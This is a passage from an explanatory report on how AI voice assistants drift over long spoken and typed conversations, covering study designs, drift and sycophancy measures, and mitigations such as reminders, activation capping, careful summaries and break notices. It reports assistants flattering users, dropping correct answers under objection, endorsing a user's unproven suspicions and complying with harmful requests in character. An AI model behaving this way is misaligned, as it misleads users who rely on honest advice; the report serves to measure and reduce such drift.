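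This arithmetic assumes that drift grows at a constant rate. If it grew at the same rates for eight exchanges and then stopped growing, text would end at 0.16 and speech at 0.20. The 0.04 difference would come entirely from speech's higher rate, not from its ten extra exchanges. Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off, although some of their evidence comes from models playing customers, not assistants.

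Measuring at several conversation lengths would show how drift changes with length. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) measured factual accuracy this way, with the same yes-or-no questions placed at the 1st, 6th, 11th, 16th or 21st turn of a conversation.

### Keeping the model and subject the same

A comparison of speech and text can easily become a comparison of different models as well. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave voice and text agents the same customer-service tasks. The voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of them in clean audio, while the text agent completed 85 per cent. But the text agent was GPT-5 with reasoning on, and the voice agents were different models built to reply in real time. The gap therefore combines the effect of speech with the difference between the models.

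A cascaded assistant avoids this problem, because the same text model can answer both groups. To study an end-to-end model, researchers could choose one that accepts text as well as sound and use three groups:

1. People type, and the model receives their text.
2. People speak, and the model receives a transcript.
3. People speak, and the model receives the sound.

A difference between the first two groups would come mainly from what people say when they speak, along with any transcription errors. A difference between the last two would come mainly from how the model handles sound.

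The assistant's instructions should also be the same in voice and text, including any limit on reply length. Companies often want shorter replies in voice, so a study with matched instructions measures the effect of speech but not the effect of switching from a company's text product to its voice product. Measuring the effect of that switch would require a separate comparison using each product's own settings.

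Researchers can assign everyone the same subject, such as a decision about a job offer, but people may talk about other things. Language models can classify the conversations to check what people discussed, as in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Fixing the subject also removes any drift that arises because people choose more personal subjects when they speak. Measuring that drift would take another pair of groups who are free to talk about anything.

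### Choosing a measure of length

Researchers can measure length in exchanges, words, minutes or tokens, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the typed conversation in the invented example has 3,000 words, takes 25 minutes and uses 4,000 tokens, while the spoken one has 1,500 words, takes 10 minutes and uses 10,000 tokens as audio. Total drift is still 0.20 for the typed conversation and 0.50 for the spoken one.

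| Measure of length | Text | Speech | Due to length | Due to a higher rate | Due to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Words | 3,000 | 1,500 | −0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Minutes | 25 | 10 | −0.12 | 1.05 | −0.63 |
| Tokens | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.30. Both conversations drift at 0.05 per thousand tokens, so speech seems to affect drift only by filling the context faster. The spoken conversation has fewer words, however, so it drifts five times as fast per word.

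The best measure of conversation length depends on which explanation for drift researchers want to test. Tokens suit the hypothesis that instructions lose influence as the context fills. Exchanges are better if the loss happens at each change of speaker, as Li and colleagues' results suggest it might. The user's word count is most relevant if the assistant's agreement builds on opinions the user has expressed. Minutes are useful for setting a time limit, but a text model has no direct information about how long anyone spent typing. Researchers should record all four measures and choose the main one before they see the results.

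Researchers comparing voice with text can't hold every measure of conversation length, such as time and number of exchanges, constant at once. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which tested whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, required at least five messages from each person in its conversation groups. Those groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on that stage than the group without a chatbot, and the study's design can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time, a limitation noted in the paper. Similarly, 20 exchanges would probably take people longer to type than to speak.

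Measuring conversations in minutes also requires a rule for idle time. In the ChatGPT trial, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used a timer that paused when people switched to another browser tab or sent nothing for more than a minute. This excludes breaks, but probably also some of the time slow typists spend on a message. Recording when people type and scroll would help distinguish breaks from slow typing.

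### Repeated probe questions

One way to measure drift is to ask the same questions at several points in a conversation and see how much the answers change. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with models that played people seeking advice. They asked what values guided the character's decisions, how the character coped with stress and what motivated the character. Software then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The formula is:

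drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*E*₀, *E*ₜ)

Here *E*₀ is the embedding of the answer given before the conversation began, and *E*ₜ is the embedding of the answer at turn *t*. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so identical answers have a drift of 0. The maximum drift is 2. If each embedding had only two numbers, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and drift would be 0.04.

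Luo and Laban asked the model these questions in a separate call that included the conversation so far, so the questions and answers never became part of the real conversation. They also used the setting that minimises random variation in wording.

An assistant would need different questions, such as "A user is sure that a colleague is plotting against them. What would you say?" Both groups should get the question in the same form, either spoken or written, or the effect of the form could look like a difference in drift.

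The formula measures how far an answer has moved, not whether it has become worse. "Resign tonight" and "Don't resign tonight" may have similar embeddings, while a sensible answer in new words may score as drift. Researchers could ask several fresh copies of the assistant the same question to find out how much variation is normal. An assistant may also describe its principles correctly without following them. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini could still state that it was supposed to sound sad after it had stopped sounding sad.

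Frantzi and colleagues measured drift without probe questions by comparing the embedding of each turn with that of the conversation's opening. This works on ordinary recordings, but the distance between embeddings also grows when someone changes the subject, so the assistant would seem to drift if a driver broke off to ask for a petrol station.

### Objections to correct answers

A sycophancy test can measure how often an assistant drops a correct answer when the user objects, as Yao and colleagues did. They also measured the share of wrong answers the assistant fixed after a valid correction. Both measures are needed because an assistant that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

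The user's correction should include a reason. If the user only names the right answer, an assistant that accepts it may be deferring to the user again. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines unsupported yielding as giving up a correct answer when the user adds no information, and rational updating as correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

Models also change answers when nobody objects. To account for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran every test twice, once with the user's objection and once with only a request to answer again. They then subtracted the rate of changed answers in the second run from the rate in the first. Under some conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26 per cent of its answers without any objection.

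This control matters even more in a study of long conversations. As an invented example, suppose that early on an assistant drops 12 per cent of its correct answers after an objection and 4 per cent when asked again neutrally. Late in the conversation, the figures are 20 and 11 per cent. The rate after an objection has risen by 8 points, but the effect of the objection, which is the difference between the two rates, has risen only from 8 points to 9. Most of the increase therefore comes from unsteadiness rather than sycophancy. Researchers would then compare how much the objection's effect grows in speech and in text.

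The objection has to be worded the same way in the voice and text groups. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answers 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild dispute had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13. If people tend to state opinions aloud and dispute answers in writing, the effect of different wording could be mistaken for an effect of voice.

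The questions should match as well, since the effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were already divided.

### Advice, tone and welcome changes

For personal advice, raters need rules about when an assistant should change its view. *FIGS* has seven rules for sycophancy and three for how well an assistant acknowledges what the user has shared. In the paper's running example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should keep saying that nothing proves intent if the team lead says "I need you to take my side", but change its view if the team lead then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. It can sympathise with the team lead's frustration in either case.

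Raters should judge individual replies, not whole conversations as in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, so that the ratings can show an increase over time.

Researchers can shuffle early and late replies and hide their positions so that raters' expectations don't influence the ratings. Some raters should read the transcript and others should hear the reply, because an assistant's voice might become warmer while its words stay balanced, which a transcript would not show. Gosai and colleagues say a key limitation of their own test is that it does not score sound. *Sympatheia* (2026), a paper on emotionally adaptive voice assistants, used a judge model that takes in audio so that pacing and vocal emotion would count, and also asked people to rate the emotion.

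Typed conversations have no audio, so raters can compare them with spoken ones only by transcript. Audio ratings can show change within spoken conversations. Raters reading transcripts may still guess which conversations were spoken from short replies or a stray "um", and a pleasant voice could make raters who hear the audio more forgiving.

All of these measures can count welcome adaptation as drift. A user may ask for blunter answers, mention that she is a nurse or start to cry, and a good assistant should respond to all three. One check is to give a fresh copy of the assistant only a short, neutral list of the facts and requests from the conversation. If the fresh copy gives much the same advice, the facts and requests are enough to explain the change. If it gives more balanced advice, something else in the history has affected the assistant. The list has to be neutral because presenting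 the user's suspicions as facts would skew the fresh copy's advice too.

### Prepared histories, simulated callers and live users

Researchers have three main ways to run such a study.

| Design | What researchers can control | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context test | Every word before the final reply | The effect of speech on the next reply | The effect of the assistant's own earlier replies |
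| Simulated spoken user | The user's goal, voice, background noise and number of turns | Change over a conversation in which the assistant produces its own replies | How long people choose to talk |
| Live users | Modality, model and assigned subject | Chosen length, and drift in real conversations | The same wording in every conversation |

A fixed-context test is the cleanest way to compare speech with text because the model can receive the same words in both forms, as in *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* However, the assistant replies are prepared in advance, which can hide drift.

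A simulated user lets the assistant produce every reply. In Ray and colleagues' system, a language model writes what the caller says, including fillers such as "um", and a synthetic voice reads it in one of seven personas. The software then adds street noise, coughs and the sound quality of a phone line. A language model also decides when the caller interrupts or says "mm-hmm". The simulation advances in steps of a fifth of a second and can wait between steps, so a slow but capable model can play the caller.

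However, the simulated caller only reads a transcript of the assistant's words, so it can't relax or open up in response to a warm voice, which is one way speech might affect drift.

Simulated users may also fail to behave as intended. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026) criticises existing voice tests for scoring the assistant without checking whether the simulated user's speech was natural. *Hear2Act* (2026), a test of whether assistants act on tone of voice, checked that the synthesised speech preserved the distinction in tone it needed before scoring any assistant.

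The simulated user can drift too, and if it starts to sound like a helpful assistant, it no longer applies the pressure the researchers planned. When Luo and Laban had two models talk using an ordinary shared transcript, human reviewers found that a model had taken on its partner's role in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the pair. Labelling the history from each model's own point of view removed the problem in their tests.

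Simulations are also poor evidence about how long people talk, because the software decides when to stop. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated customers of the bank Nubank in text chats that ended when the customer's goal was met or seemed out of reach, or when the chat hit a limit. The simulations were still useful for comparing versions of the bank's support agent, because the simulated scores for four versions closely tracked the scores from real customers.

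A full study would start with live users, because only they can show how long people choose to talk. With participants' consent, the researchers could then replay the recorded conversations as sound and as transcripts to isolate the effect of sound. Simulated users could help with rare cases, such as two-hour conversations, that would be expensive to collect from people.

### People who leave early

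The people still talking after 20 exchanges may differ from those who left after ten. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant drifts by 0.01 per exchange with half of the users and by 0.03 with the other half. Average drift after ten exchanges is 0.20. If the users with less drift then leave, the average after 20 exchanges is 0.60, compared with 0.40 if everyone had stayed. Drift would seem to speed up even though it was steady in every conversation. If people instead left because the assistant had become too flattering, drift would seem to slow down.

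Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring drift at fixed points from the start, so that people who leave early still contribute results. They can check whether the assistant had already drifted more or less with people who left after the tenth exchange than with those who stayed. They should also publish the share of people remaining in each group at each point, since unequal dropout would undo part of the randomisation.

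In the groups that can stop at any time, leaving is part of the result, so the analysis should include everyone, even someone who gives up after one exchange. In the groups asked for 20 exchanges, early exits leave gaps in the data. For a yes-or-no measure, researchers can fill these gaps twice, once as if the assistant had dropped every missing answer and once as if it had kept them all. If speech has more drift than text even when the gaps are filled in the way least favourable to that result, early exits can't explain the difference. Huang and Zhang used similar worst-case limits for replies that their software could not score.

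### What companies could publish

Companies have session-length data that outside researchers lack, and could publish it without releasing any conversations. The most useful figures would be the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of exchanges, words, active minutes and tokens per session. Companies should report these separately for speech, text and mixed sessions on the same type of device, and include abandoned attempts. They could also report the user's share of the words and how often the software shortened the context.

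To measure drift, a company could randomly sample sessions from users who had agreed to it and put standard probe questions to copies of those sessions. It would keep only the scores and publish averages by modality and session length. Rounding the figures and leaving out any group with fewer than, say, 1,000 people would help protect privacy. The company would also have to check successive releases against each other, because subtracting one table from the next can reveal a small group that neither table lists.

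A chatbot company could also run an experiment without forcing anyone to speak, by showing a prominent voice button to a random half of its users. Nubank already compares versions of its support agent by randomly assigning customers to them. Suppose the button raised the share of people who use voice from 20 to 30 per cent, and average drift across that whole half rose by 0.03. Dividing 0.03 by the 10-point increase (0.10) gives an effect of 0.30 for the people who switched to voice because of the button.

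That calculation assumes the button affects drift only by leading people to use voice. It also gives only the total effect of voice. To separate the effect of length from that of modality, the company would still have to measure drift in spoken and text conversations of the same length.

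## Ways to limit drift in spoken sessions

Developers can try to limit drift by reminding the model of its instructions, intervening in its internal activity or changing the history it receives. They can also encourage shorter sessions. Most experiments so far have used text rather than speech.

### Reminding the model of its instructions

If instructions lose influence as a conversation grows, repeating them near the end of the context should help. Leins and colleagues tested when to give these reminders and what to put in them. Four text models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, or about seven minutes of talk at the pace of the earlier example.

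Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's recent messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. A falling score meant the student was slipping out of character.

In some conversations, the software sent reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, it sent one only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The reminder was either two general sentences about staying in character or the full character description. In another group, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short correction, for example telling the student to show more restlessness.

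| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slower decline than with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

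The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could first have an effect. With specific corrections, the score fell by 7.7 points in total, but only about 1.6 points of that drop came after turn 8. Starting the reminders sooner might have prevented some of the earlier loss.

Waiting for drift before reminding the assistant had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. With waiting, the typical conversation received four or five general reminders or full descriptions, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

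The effect also wore off quickly. The software removed each reminder after one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points from one rating to the next when no reminder came between them, and barely changed when one did. Part of that difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before any reminders.

The 87 per cent figure probably overstates the benefit of specific corrections. Leins and colleagues used the same questionnaire to write the corrections and to measure the result, so the corrections could have raised the score without making the character more convincing. The method also needs judges and an extra model, and the researchers did not measure their running costs.

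A voice assistant could receive such reminders as text that the user doesn't hear. The full character description was about 220 tokens, which is within GPT-Live's limit of 500 tokens per insertion. A commercial assistant's instructions can be far longer, so its developer would need to condense them. A monitoring model could write specific corrections while the user is talking. For the woman with the job offer, it might write, "You have heard only her side. Ask what else could explain the meeting."

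It is uncertain whether reminders would reduce sycophancy in a voice assistant. The reminders in the experiment kept models in a role that differed from their normal behavior, whereas a voice assistant would need help to avoid adopting the user's view.

### Restating the instruction before each reply

A model can also produce the reminder itself. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking speech models to state the requested speaking style before each reply after the first. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, from the first reply to the later ones.

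| Model | Requested style | Drop without restating | Drop with restating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Sad | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Indian accent | 49.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Slow | 20.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | Sad | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live | Sad | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Sad | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Fast | 27.0 | 29.0 |

Having the model restate the instruction reduced the drop in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and style that Lin and colleagues tested. It did little for Step-Audio 2 mini, which often stated the wrong style or gave an irrelevant answer. Having the software insert the correct instruction would be safer for such a model.

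The extra step could slow a spoken conversation. At 150 words a minute, saying a ten-word instruction aloud takes four seconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second could produce it silently in about a quarter of a second, roughly the usual gap between speakers in human conversation. The software could avoid even that delay by having the model write the instruction while the user is still talking, because the instruction doesn't depend on what the user says. Full-duplex systems have no fixed turns, so their developers would also have to decide when the model should write it.

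This is the most direct test of a remedy in speech, but it concerned tone, accent and speed. Restating an instruction to challenge weak claims may not make a model challenge them, just as Tang and colleagues' text models often agreed with false claims even when they had reasoned correctly.

### Keeping internal activity in its usual range

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent persona drift by changing a model's activations as it produces a reply. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. If the activations fall below that minimum, the software moves them back up to it:

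new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

In this formula, *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the minimum. The product *h*·*v* gives the position along the axis. In the earlier two-number example, the axis followed the first number, and the assistant's average position was 4. With a minimum of 4, activations of (2, 5) would become (4, 5), while (4.5, 5) would stay the same. The method leaves the second number unchanged, so it need not disturb what the model represents about the subject.

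Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the default assistant's average position. They applied it in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They then gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and an instruction to play a character likely to comply. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent.

It did not lower scores on four tests of other abilities: following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and minimums, so the method might do less well on new tests.

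The evidence from longer conversations consists of individual replays. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and no longer wanted to talk to anyone else. The uncapped model went along with this, while the capped model suggested contact with other people. Both runs used the same user messages, although a real person might have responded differently to the capped model's replies. The replays are encouraging, but they don't show how much capping reduces drift in general, and none tested whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure.

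Capping requires no extra reply from the model, so it should add little delay in speech. But it requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a voice model through an API don't normally have. An end-to-end speech model would also need its own axis and tests. Lu and colleagues call using the method in products an open challenge.

Capping might also interfere with characters that users want, such as a pirate in a bedtime story. In one replay, the capped Qwen still played a broker of inside information but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is reassuring, but none of the four ability tests covered storytelling.

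Other approaches also change the model. As Leins and colleagues explain, Li and colleagues developed a way to reserve a minimum share of the model's attention for its instructions, however long the conversation becomes. Another group reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent by training models with rewards for staying in character. This training would add no delay during a call, but only organisations able to retrain the model could use it.

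### Summaries, fresh starts and transcripts

Shortening the conversation history removes some of the material that might cause drift, but a summary can preserve the drift. Ding and colleagues found that summarising long text sessions did little on average to change how far models had drifted from their usual manner.

Suppose the software summarises the drive after the assistant has started to agree that the woman should resign tonight. Here are two possible summaries:

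| Subject | Summary that preserves the drift | More careful summary |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | "Her manager is forcing her out." | "She thinks her manager wants her gone. She mentions a meeting she was left out of." |
| Resigning | "We agreed that she should resign tonight." | "Early advice: wait for the written contract. It has not arrived." |
| Her request | Missing | "Tell her if she is being unfair to her manager." |

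The first summary accurately reflects the end of the conversation, but it presents her suspicion as a fact and the assistant's agreement as a decision. A new copy of the model would start from both. Developers could instruct the summariser to record who made each claim, keep early advice and the user's requests, and leave out the assistant's later opinions. This proposal is untested, and the summary may still be one-sided if the conversation was.

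Starting a new chat removes the earlier turns from the context, but not necessarily everything the assistant has stored about the user. When ChatGPT's chat-history setting is on, new conversations may include details OpenAI considers relevant from past ones. This could undo the benefit of starting a new chat, because Jain and colleagues found that a short memory profile often increased sycophancy more than the full history did.

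A temporary chat is closer to a fresh start. By default, it uses no memory or custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Since August 2026, users have been able to turn on personalisation, but only when they start the chat. The disadvantage is that the user has to repeat anything that still matters. The woman would have to give her salary and rent again, and the assistant would lose its early advice along with its later agreement.

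Developers using an end-to-end model can also replace old audio with transcripts. In a speech test, this raised Muse-Spark's pass rate by 20 points but did not improve Qwen3.8 Omni's. The test did not measure sycophancy. Keeping the latest few turns as audio would preserve the speaker's tone where it is most likely to matter.

### Break reminders

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a reminder during long sessions. Its example pop-up read, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?", with buttons labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) did not say how long a session had to be to trigger a reminder or whether the reminders made people stop.

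OpenAI has since made reminders more frequent for teenagers who use ChatGPT for extended periods, according to *OpenAI adds teen safety & learning tools to ChatGPT* (Tarre, 2026). Its separate ChatGPT experience for teens also includes reminders.

A pop-up break reminder suits someone who is looking at a screen. Users would apparently have to click or tap it to continue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*. A reminder like this is useless if a driver doesn't see it, and trying to respond to it while driving would be unsafe. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Voice describes notices about usage limits but doesn't mention break reminders, spoken or otherwise. Since August 2026, an iPhone's lock screen has been able to show content from a Live conversation, but the user still has to look at it.

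Claude's reminders are instead based on total daily use. Users choose a daily amount of time, and a reminder appears when they reach it, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. They can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. Someone who has many short chats could get a reminder even if none was long enough for much drift, and someone with a high daily limit could have one very long session without seeing any.

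A spoken reminder would reach hands-free users, but they couldn't ignore it as easily as a pop-up. A 20-word reminder takes eight seconds to say and might interrupt someone mid-thought. An assistant that waited for a natural pause would be less likely to interrupt.

A break alone may not change much. In Wolter and colleagues' experiment, most people went straight back to the same topic after an interruption, and the assistant's context would be the same after a break. A reminder that repeats the early advice might be more useful: "We've talked for half an hour. Earlier, I suggested waiting for the written contract. Has anything changed?" The woman would hear advice she can't scroll back to, and it would be among the model's most recent turns again. But if the model wrote the reminder after drifting, it might repeat its later advice instead, so the software would need to save the early advice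 separately.

### California's companion chatbot law

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires some chatbot companies to provide periodic notices. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law doesn't require periodic notices for adults. They must be told the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human, which a realistic voice could make more likely.

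An earlier version would have required a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours afterwards, for adults as well as minors, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging greater use.

The final law requires notices to be "clear and conspicuous" but does not specify whether a voice assistant must say them aloud. Someone washing dishes would be unlikely to see a message on a locked phone. The law also exempts some stand-alone voice-controlled speakers if they do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. A smart speaker whose assistant acts more like a companion might therefore lose the exemption.

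Three hours is also very long compared with the conversations in which researchers have found drift. At the earlier example's pace, it amounts to 360 exchanges, whereas the speech models in Lin and colleagues' study lost a requested style within four. A teenager could talk through a ninety-minute drive without the law requiring a notice. On ChatGPT's Plus plan, the first notice would be due just as the user reached the daily limit for Live. The law may help with overuse, but its notices come too late to protect much against drift.

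### Session limits and automatic endings

A shorter session gives an assistant less time to drift, but a limit strict enough to prevent all drift would make many ordinary conversations impossible. Limits such as ChatGPT's three hours a day allow far more talk than the experiments covered. They also leave the existing context in place if the user resumes the same chat.

Copilot's desktop toolbar ends a session after a period of silence. This prevents a forgotten session from continuing but won't do much to limit drift, because silence adds little to the context. It could also cut off someone who pauses to think, and a hands-free user may not see the on-screen warning.

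Time limits are hardest on people who depend on voice, such as those who cannot type because of an injury. OpenAI's suggestion to continue in text when a call ends may not help them. ChatGPT Voice already requires people to approve some actions on screen rather than by voice. A strict time limit would add another obstacle, while shortening the conversation history or sending the model a silent reminder would let these users keep talking.

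Parents can set stricter limits. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent with a linked account can turn off a teenager's access to voice or block ChatGPT during chosen hours. Neither setting changes how the assistant behaves during a conversation.

### A plainer voice and a transcript to review

A less effusive voice might make an assistant's agreement less persuasive, but the assistant might still agree just as much. It could still tell a user "You should resign tonight" in a flat tone. In the ChatGPT trial, the assigned mode had no significant effect on the four main outcomes, so there is little evidence that choosing a neutral voice protects users.

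Instructions about content, such as to avoid praise and mention other explanations, would address sycophancy more directly. ChatGPT's preset personalities don't currently apply to Live, but users can ask it to change its tone or response style during a conversation. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of such requests can fade, so users may need to repeat them.

A transcript can help people notice changes they missed while listening. Copilot's live transcripts are on by default on desktop but off on phones, according to Microsoft, so phone users may have to turn them on.

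The woman can't read the transcript while driving, but once she parks, she could compare the assistant's first advice about resigning with its last. If it first told her to wait for the contract and later told her to resign that night, she can check, before sending the letter, whether she gave it any new facts in between.
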